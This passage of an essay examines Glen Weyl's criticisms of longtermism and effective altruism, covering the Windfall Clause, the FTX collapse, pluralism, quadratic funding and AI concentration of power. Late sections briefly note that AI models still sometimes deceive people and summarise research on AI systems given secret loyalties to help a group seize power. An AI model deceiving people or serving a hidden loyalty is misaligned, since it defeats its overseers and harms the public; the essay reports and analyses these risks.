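Righetti raised this problem by asking what a policymaker should have done about global warming in the 1950s, when the evidence was thin but early action could have achieved a lot. Weyl's own grandfather had faced the same difficulty, having pioneered a theory of global cooling that turned out to be completely wrong. Weyl would have supported research that promised clearer answers, but he was more sceptical of work like string theory, in which physicists reason at length with no experimental test in sight. He also thought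 that persuading people to change how they lived would have been nearly impossible without much stronger evidence. Few longtermists would disagree with doing the research first, and the dispute was over whether AI safety in 2022 looked more like early climate science or string theory.

### Long chains of reasoning

Weyl distrusted reasoning about the distant future on any subject. He said people can argue themselves into almost anything if they rely on deduction and do not keep checking it against history or data. Agreement within a small community does not remove the danger. He said he had often made enormous mistakes himself when he treated a problem as pure mathematics.

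He compared the difficulty to L'Hôpital's rule from calculus, which applies when one quantity is divided by another and both shrink to zero. Zero divided by zero has no definite value, so the rule is to compare how fast each quantity is shrinking. For example, as x shrinks to zero, 3x divided by x stays at 3, while x² divided by x also shrinks to zero.

Weyl did not make the analogy precise, but it fits a common longtermist calculation, which multiplies a tiny chance of affecting the far future by an enormous number of lives. Suppose the chance halves every century while the number of lives at stake grows by a factor of 2.1. After 5,000 years, their product is more than eleven times its starting value. If the growth factor is 1.9 instead, the product falls to about a thirteenth of its starting value. The result depends almost entirely on rates that nobody can know that precisely.

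Moorhouse replied that longtermism does not require this sort of prediction. He said it takes no long chain of reasoning to see that if an asteroid kills everyone tomorrow, there will be no humans in a thousand years. Weyl called this fair, but said people can easily be persuaded without longtermism that such an asteroid would be bad. He worried about conclusions that people can reach only through longtermism. Where it overlaps with other outlooks, he thought it a "nice contributor", just as agreement among many religions is a good basis for a moral consensus. Righetti agreed with Weyl about actions that might make the collision either more or less likely. He thought that multiplying that kind of doubt by a vast future gives a very fragile answer.

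The asteroid example shows that a short argument can be enough to justify preventing a disaster, but it doesn't settle how much to spend on asteroids when the money could go to malaria instead. Anyone who puts asteroids first for the sake of trillions of future people is again relying on the fragile multiplication.

The existential risk researcher Luke Kemp and a co-author also criticised their field for lacking a rigorous and safe methodology. In the EA Forum post *Luke Kemp and I just published a paper which criticises existential risk*, the co-author complained that their case for democracy had met far more suspicion than orthodox ideas with almost no peer-reviewed research behind them.

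### Generativity and the Windfall Clause

Longtermism disappointed Weyl most because it had produced so few concrete ideas that people outside the movement could use. He called producing such ideas generativity, and had come to value it through quadratic voting. He said that he and Posner had foreseen none of quadratic voting's most effective uses in *Radical Markets*. Other people had found these uses, which included computer games and work by the governments of Taiwan and Colorado, by playing with the idea. Similarly, he said, designers of virtual-reality headsets learned little about them from controlled trials and a great deal from the strange things that users did with them.

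Weyl complained that longtermists mostly proposed spending more on longtermist research and AI safety, which amounted to saying that their own work was important and needed money. This criticism is a little unfair, because research usually needs funding before it produces results. Weyl admired J. C. R. Licklider, an American defence official whose grants helped to create the internet and the personal computer long before most people could use either. In Weyl's telling, however, Licklider's researchers paid close attention to users from the start.

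Weyl did not expect religions to pass this test. He said that Christianity had given the world art and people with certain attitudes, and that nobody should look to it for political ideas. The complaint therefore applies to longtermists only to the extent that they want to change policy, which many of them do.

The one concrete product that his friends had mentioned to him was the Windfall Clause, and he thought it was a bad one. He remembered it as a rule that if an AI generates more than 1% of global GDP, "all that money" should go to some good cause, though he added "something like that". O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, had proposed something much milder. A company would promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits from AI, using brackets like those of an income tax:

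| Profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this bracket that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It would owe about $488 billion, a little under a tenth of its profit. Weyl thought a company would give up everything once its profit reached 1% of world output, but at that point it would owe about 0.9% of its profit.

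The real clause is more open to Weyl's criticism than the one he remembered, because a company that keeps nine tenths of such a fortune also keeps most of the power that comes with it. He called the idea a huge distraction that discouraged political action. He offered to explain in detail, but the hosts moved on.

O'Keefe and colleagues had already considered the objection that governments should tax the money instead. They accepted that taxation might be better overall and allowed for it. But they argued that the clause could start sooner, since its supporters need to convince only individual firms, not political majorities, and that it could share the money across borders. Weyl wants the public to have a say in such decisions, so for him it is a fault that the clause doesn't need a majority. The clause also depends on firms signing while a windfall still looks unlikely. At a 1% chance of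 a windfall, the promise would cost a firm about $649 million in present terms, and a firm that thinks its chances are better has more reason to refuse.

*Democratising AI* (2023) presents the clause again, as a middle way of sharing the profits of AI. Two of the paper's authors had helped write the original proposal, so this is weak evidence that outsiders found the clause useful.

Moorhouse defended longtermists with the example of biosecurity, arguing that waiting for the next pandemic to prove a precaution valuable means waiting too long. Weyl agreed that the work was important but again cited Taiwan, whose success he attributed to a well-functioning society rather than to effective altruists working on biosecurity. This does not answer Moorhouse's point about when proof becomes available. But Moorhouse's argument would justify almost any spending on prevention if nobody could ask for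 results before the disaster. Weyl's standard allows a compromise, since outsiders can use and judge a cheap diagnostic test or a better mask before a pandemic begins.

Weyl thought effective altruists could accept his criticism without giving up consequentialism, the view that actions are right or wrong according to their results. Consequentialists also have reason to want useful ideas. He said he hoped effective altruists, as well as Catholics, Jews and Unitarians, would fund RadicalxChange, and he saw nothing wrong with taking their money. He also sketched, without working out the details, a way for quadratic funding, which matches donations so that many small donors outweigh one large one, to serve future generations. A project would keep earning matching money as later donors joined the earlier ones, so long-lived projects could receive a great deal.

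### The objections in late 2026

Weyl gave this interview before ChatGPT existed. By late 2026, AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. In early 2022, anyone who expected machines to do such work had to rely partly on assumptions about intelligence, but now people can watch them do it. The comparison with the Second Coming has therefore lost most of its force as a point about evidence. The group that Weyl accused of relying on faith was also right to take the possibility seriously when most people did not, which counts in favour of its way of reasoning. This does not affect his complaint that the group was rude about religion.

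The part of the forecast that matters most to longtermists is that people will lose control of capable machines, and the existence of such machines does not prove it. Developers and governments now test AI models for deception and dangerous skills, so the question is no longer purely speculative. But predicting the behaviour of a much more powerful model from tests of today's models still requires assumptions.

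The fragility argument has held up better. Early writers on alignment often pictured a machine that pursued an explicit goal by logical planning, but the systems that arrived had learned from huge amounts of human writing. Those writers were broadly right to expect powerful AI, but much of their detailed reasoning had to change. However, worrying about AI no longer requires much thought about the distant future, because people alive today have plenty to lose. That makes AI more like the asteroid, which Weyl was content to plan for. His objection still applies to anyone who ranks AI above other problems by counting people not yet born.

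His claim that AI safety had produced no great insight was already doubtful when he made it. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of them working on long-term safety, published a method for training a system on people's judgements about which of two outputs is better. In January 2022, OpenAI reported using this method to make its language models follow instructions. Developers now routinely use versions of it, and some also train models on written principles. These methods are imperfect, and models still sometimes deceive people, but this training helps make AI assistants usable for a vast number of people outside the movement, which is what Weyl's test requires.

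Weyl could reply that longtermism does not deserve the credit, since any company selling an assistant wants it to follow instructions. The same training made language models much easier to sell, which probably sped up the race he had hoped rationalists would help to limit. It also leaves the developer to choose whose judgements and which principles go into the training.

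## After FTX: Weyl's later remarks and his pluralist alternative, 2022 to 2026

Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was the best-known person to take up earning to give. In November 2022 FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and the company could not repay them because much of the money had gone to Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research. It filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. A judge later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud and money laundering, according to Wired's *The Deaths of Effective Altruism* (2024).

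Bankman-Fried's ties to EA went back to his student days. Tiku (2022) reported in *The do-gooder movement that shielded Sam Bankman-Fried from scrutiny* that the philosopher William MacAskill, one of EA's founders, met him at MIT and encouraged him to get a high-paying job in finance. Alameda's first employees came from the movement, and the firm's first $50 million came through an EA connection. In 2022 his FTX Future Fund, which MacAskill advised, committed over $160 million in grants. According to Burja's *What the collapse of FTX means for effective altruism*, tens of millions of this went to EA organisations.

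Weyl seems to have published nothing about FTX's collapse. He had warned about EA's money and reputation more than three years earlier, but he has not publicly said that the collapse proved him right.

### Cover and unchecked money

In 2019 Weyl had told Wiblin that EA's career advice could give a cover story to people who wanted to get rich anyway. Tiku reported that Bankman-Fried's closeness to EA often deflected the scrutiny that an executive who got rich quickly in an unregulated offshore industry might expect. One example was Bankman-Fried's interview with Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, in which Wiblin laughed off the idea that the promise to give away the fortune was insincere. MacAskill admitted that goodwill from EA might have helped Bankman-Fried. "If that goodwill laundered fraud, I am ashamed," he wrote, in a statement reprinted in Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy*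 (2022).

Weyl had been thinking of people who were never sincere, and it is unclear whether Bankman-Fried was one of them. When a Vox journalist asked Bankman-Fried days after the bankruptcy whether the ethics had been "mostly a front", he said yes, but that this was not all of it. Tiku thought he might be trying to protect EA by denying that he had ever belonged to it. MacAskill, who had known him since 2012, remembered a thoughtful person with strong moral motives. Weyl's warning about cover applies either way, because a good reputation deflects scrutiny even when it is undeserved. But EA's good name was only one reason people trusted Bankman-Fried. Professional investors such as Sequoia Capital, which had much more reason to examine FTX, also missed the fraud.

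Weyl had also complained that effective altruists used their money to change the world with little feedback from the people affected. The Future Fund fits this description quite well. Its largest grants went to the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview Philanthropy, and Tiku reported that MacAskill and the fund's chief executive, Nick Beckstead, were advisers there. Bankman-Fried also spent nearly $36 million on the 2022 American elections, most of it through a committee that backed candidates who prioritized preventing pandemics. When the money ran out, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it probably could not pay many of the grants it had promised.

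However, more feedback from the people Bankman-Fried's donations affected would not have stopped the theft. He could have committed the same crime to spend the money on himself. The victims were FTX's customers, who needed ordinary protections such as separate accounts and a board that would check those accounts.

MacAskill thinks hubris and poor controls explain the fraud at FTX better than a calculation from EA principles does. In *A personal statement on FTX*, he thought it more likely than not that FTX's leaders had used customers' deposits to bail out Alameda, and said that a clear-thinking effective altruist should strongly oppose "ends justify the means" reasoning. He discussed the causes at length in Clearer Thinking's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (2024), drawing on research into white-collar crime. This research suggests that most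 fraudsters do not weigh the gains against the risk of punishment, and fail to think of what they are doing as fraud.

Other writers blamed the ideas. In *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen*, Matthews (2022) attributed the collapse to "profound philosophical errors". The economist Brad DeLong argued that EA obliges people to take any bet with a positive expected value, however likely it is to ruin them. Suppose a gambler can bet repeatedly at even money with a 60% chance of winning. If she stakes everything ten times in a row, she multiplies her money by about six on average, but she has a 99.4% chance of ending with nothing. Under the Kelly criterion, a rule for making a fortune grow as fast as possible in the long run, she would stake only a fifth of her money each time. Bankman-Fried had publicly defended the bolder approach, telling the economist Tyler Cowen in 2022 that,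 with some caveats, he would keep accepting a gamble with a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of destroying it.

The two explanations are compatible. Bankman-Fried's taste for enormous bets could explain why Alameda needed rescuing, while hubris and missing controls could explain why he rescued it with customers' money. MacAskill is probably right that EA's principles, carefully applied, would have forbidden the fraud. But an overconfident person who answers to nobody will not apply them carefully, which is a good reason to want the outside checks Weyl wanted.

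### Pluralism as an answer

Weyl had set out his alternative in *Why I Am a Pluralist*, nine months before FTX collapsed. He defines pluralism as the view that no single group or way of knowing should rule, and that institutions and technology should help different groups cooperate. He does not want to treat even humanity as a whole as the one group that matters. He also wants groups to answer to their members and to change over time, which separates him from fascists and from conservatives who would keep existing groups as they are.

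Weyl objects to the overuse of formal methods, arguing that no single kind of reasoning can find the best way to organise society. Even within economics, he says, specialists in public finance mostly ignore market power, while specialists in industrial organisation mostly ignore inequality. He would rather connect such fields for particular purposes than look for one theory to replace them. On this view, an estimate of lives saved per dollar is useful evidence but should not settle a question alone. This gives little help to a donor who must choose between malaria nets and legal aid on a single budget.

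Weyl's answer to closed groups is to give a view more credence when people from different groups share it. This has a sound statistical basis. If any two group members' errors have a correlation of r, the average of n members' estimates is as informative as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.2, a hundred people are equivalent to about 4.8 independent ones, and seven thousand, roughly Tiku's figure for EA's membership, are equivalent to just under five. Recruiting more of the same people therefore adds almost nothing, but adding a second such group whose errors are unrelated to the first's would double the total. The physicist Cristopher Moore, appearing with Weyl in Santa Fe Institute's *Glen Weyl & Cris Moore on Plurality, Governance, and Decentralized Society*, made the same point when he said that ten similar people who tell you the same thing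 give you somewhere between one and ten bits of information.

The 0.2 is only an illustration, and nobody knows the true figure for EA. Outsiders can also share errors. For years most people treated powerful AI as science fiction, and asking more people would not have corrected the mistake.

Weyl's fullest statement of his position on AI is a paper he wrote with six others. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) argued that the leading laboratories were trying to build machines that compete with people and work independently of them, and that this concentrates money and decisions in a few hands. It criticized both AI optimists, who want a small group to build a wonderful machine, and pessimists, who want tight control to prevent a catastrophe, because both give a few people enormous power. It compared OpenAI, which was directing about $1 billion with some 150 employees,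 to the Soviet state planning agency.

As an alternative, they wanted technology that complements people, lets them help set its goals and develops through many separate projects. Their examples included Wikipedia and Taiwan's experiments in online democracy. They also doubted the Windfall Clause because it covers only income and takes effect only after the people who control AI have accumulated great wealth. Weyl did not get to explain this reason on Hear This Idea.

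Siddarth and colleagues predicted that the laboratories' approach would be unproductive, but it led to the AI agents that companies now use for long and difficult tasks. They were more accurate about concentration, because only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models. They were also kinder to alignment researchers than Weyl had been in 2019. They counted these researchers among the people already working towards the alternative, although they feared that alignment work could make the industry look more responsible than it was.

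### Three visions of technology

Weyl groups the political hopes that people attach to technology into three visions, whose names match three future governments in the computer game Civilization VI:

- **Corporate libertarianism** uses markets and cryptography to free individuals from governments and other inherited institutions.
- **Synthetic technocracy** relies on experts to build powerful AI and share out the wealth, perhaps through a basic income.
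- **Digital democracy** uses technology to help people deliberate and govern themselves.

Weyl, who favours digital democracy, used his pluralism essay to criticise the field of AI for seeking one general intelligence to optimise everything, and Web3, the movement to rebuild the internet on blockchains, for treating people as isolated individuals. Bankman-Fried's career connected AI and Web3, since he made his fortune in cryptocurrency and pledged to spend it on EA causes, especially on reducing existential risks such as those from powerful AI. Weyl told the Santa Fe Institute's podcast that he had himself gone from being a "total basher" of Web3 to "something of a figure" in it.

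*Plurality*, the book he published with Audrey Tang in 2024, develops the third vision. They wrote it as an open-source project whose many contributors helped to govern it. In *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell*, Buterin (2024) explained that Weyl had come to think institutions should build on the connections between people. Weyl's earlier mechanisms had mostly treated people as separate individuals, which caused trouble when he tried to use them.

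### Quadratic voting and quadratic funding

In quadratic voting, each person receives a budget of credits to spend on the questions they care about. One vote on a question costs one credit, two votes cost four and three cost nine. Each additional vote costs more, roughly in proportion to the number already bought, so a voter who cares three times as much about a question will buy about three times as many votes. A thousand people who spend one credit each on a question together have as much influence as one person who spends a million.

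Quadratic funding, which Weyl devised with Buterin and Zoë Hitzig, applies the same idea to donations. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its gifts. A matching pool pays the difference between that amount and what the donors gave. A government, a foundation or a rich donor has to fill the pool.

| Gifts | Donors give | Project receives | Pool pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gift of $100 | $100 | $100 | $0 |
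| Four gifts of $25 | $100 | $400 | $300 |
| 100 gifts of $1 | $100 | $10,000 | $9,900 |

The rule corrects the underfunding of shared goods such as parks and free software. With ordinary donations, people stop giving when another dollar to the project is worth less than a dollar to them, even if it would also benefit thousands of others. Under quadratic funding, let S be the sum of the square roots of all the gifts. One more dollar from a donor who has already given c dollars brings the project about S/√c dollars. She therefore keeps giving until an extra dollar in the project's budget is worth only √c/S dollars to her. If every donor does the same, these values add up to one dollar, so the project grows until another dollar spent on it benefits the donors by one dollar in total, which is the ideal level of funding.

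This result depends on donors acting separately and in their own interest. A cheater can divide $100 among a hundred fake accounts and collect $9,900 from the pool. One remedy is to check that each account belongs to a different person. Weyl, Buterin and Puja Ohlhaver also proposed digital credentials that people cannot sell or transfer, so that a fake account would need a believable history of schools, jobs and memberships.

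Collusion is harder to prevent because the participants are real people. A hundred friends can agree to give a dollar each to a project that benefits only one of them, and even honest friends who care about one another will draw more from the pool than the theory intends. The subsidy is a sum over pairs of donors. Each pair of $1 donors adds $2, and a hundred donors form 4,950 pairs, which gives the $9,900 subsidy. Buterin's remedy is to reduce the amount for pairs who seem close, for example because they often support the same projects.

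Suppose the rule cuts the subsidy for close pairs by 90%. If all the donors are friends, their project receives $1,090. If they come from two groups of 50 with no ties between them, it receives $5,590, because the 2,500 pairs with one donor in each group keep their full subsidy. The rule applies Weyl's principle that agreement between different groups should count for more.

But somebody has to decide who is close to whom. Weyl admits that this could require an intrusive view of everybody's relationships, and hopes that decentralised software can avoid it. He also admits that people would have a reason to hide their ties, but thinks they would usually want the status that comes with belonging to a group, and observes that people rarely hide their social identity for small advantages. This argument is weak on the internet, where people can easily open a second account.

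The correction also makes the system harder to understand, because a discount based on a map of social ties has many of the "knobs" that Weyl and Buterin warned about in 2018. Weyl calls legitimacy perhaps the most serious challenge to his programme, and accepts that designers may have to choose simpler rules that work less well. He also worries that experts could design a rule that looks neutral but favours themselves, which is much the same as his complaint about technocrats.

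The subsidy can also become very large. If 10,000 people give $1 each, the project receives $100 million under the formula, almost all of it from the pool. In practice, organisers fix the size of the pool and shrink every match to fit. This limits the cost but weakens the mathematical case for the rule, since an extra dollar from a donor no longer brings in as much as the theory requires. Whoever fills the pool still decides how large it is and usually which projects may apply.

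A large EA donor could use such a pool to give up some power over where the money goes. However, quadratic funding counts the preferences of people who donate, and many of the people EA's global health charities help have little to give. Giving equal credits to everyone affected would solve this in principle, but the organiser would have to identify and reach them all. People who do not yet exist cannot take part under either system.

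### Superintelligence and the concentration of power

Weyl's recent statements have mostly been about AI. In Foresight Institute's *Can we use AI to build a fairer society?*, a podcast from May 2025, he argued that AI could make government more participatory and less centralised if people design it to do so. In November he gave a lecture at Harvard. Its abstract, in Berkman Klein Center's *How to be the Superintelligence You've Been Waiting For* (2025), describes religions, corporations, markets and democracies as existing superintelligences. He told the audience that separating AI from people makes systems dangerous and unproductive, according to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025).

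He repeated the lecture at Columbia on 1 December. According to the Columbia Data Science Institute's *Why Glen Weyl Says Superintelligence Is Already Here and It's Social*, he said that "we are the superintelligence" and urged people to design institutions in which human and machine intelligence work together. His co-author Tang made the same argument at MIT in May 2026. In *We the People Are Truly the Superintelligence*, Tang (2026) wanted AI to be "on tap, not on top".

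The comparison with corporations is useful because corporations can do things that no individual can, and societies have had centuries of practice at restraining them. But it is less comforting than Weyl makes it sound. The East India Company conquered much of India before the British government brought it under control, and Weyl himself thinks the technology industry is unaccountable today. The comparison also has the same weakness as the genius dictator analogy, since a corporation needs employees and an AI system might not. The abstract refers to the "disappointing real-world performance" of artificial superintelligence, a description that is hard to defend after a year of rapid progress.

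Pluralism does not settle how widely people should be able to use powerful AI. Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, argued for spreading it broadly because concentrated power is the greatest risk, and noted that many safety thinkers instead prefer a few tightly controlled models. Wide access makes it harder for one group to dominate, but it also helps anyone who wants to make a biological weapon. Weyl's principles allow a middle course in which several public bodies share control of the most dangerous systems, since he objects to isolated individuals as well as to central rulers.

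Some longtermists now work on the concentration of power. In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published *AI-Enabled Coups* for Forethought, a research organisation with close ties to EA. They argued that would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that AI could remove this need. A leader could replace those people with obedient machines, developers could give AI systems a secret loyalty, or a small group could keep the best systems for planning and hacking to itself. They recommended rules against using AI to seize power, audits for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to AI systems so that each can check the others.

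This largely answers Weyl's objection that alignment researchers ignore who controls the AI. Forethought, like Weyl, considers an AI that perfectly obeys a dictator a failure. The remedies resemble his demand for divided power but are more specific than anything he proposed in 2019. There is no sign that the researchers took the idea from Weyl.

It does less to answer his complaint about who does the thinking. A few specialists identified the danger and addressed most of their advice to AI companies and governments, so the public appears mainly as the people the safeguards protect. That may be reasonable for an urgent technical problem, and a law against coups is easy for anyone to understand. But preventing a coup is only a minimum, because a company could respect every safeguard and still make decisions about work, education and public debate that affect billions of people who had no say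 in them.

MacAskill has also moved closer to Weyl on one point. In early 2026 he argued that people should not aim for a particular utopia, because they know too little about the best future and could make their mistakes permanent. He thought it would be safer for a coalition of democracies to build superintelligence than for any single country or company to do so. Elected governments would have a stronger mandate than a company, but most of the world's people would have no vote in the coalition.
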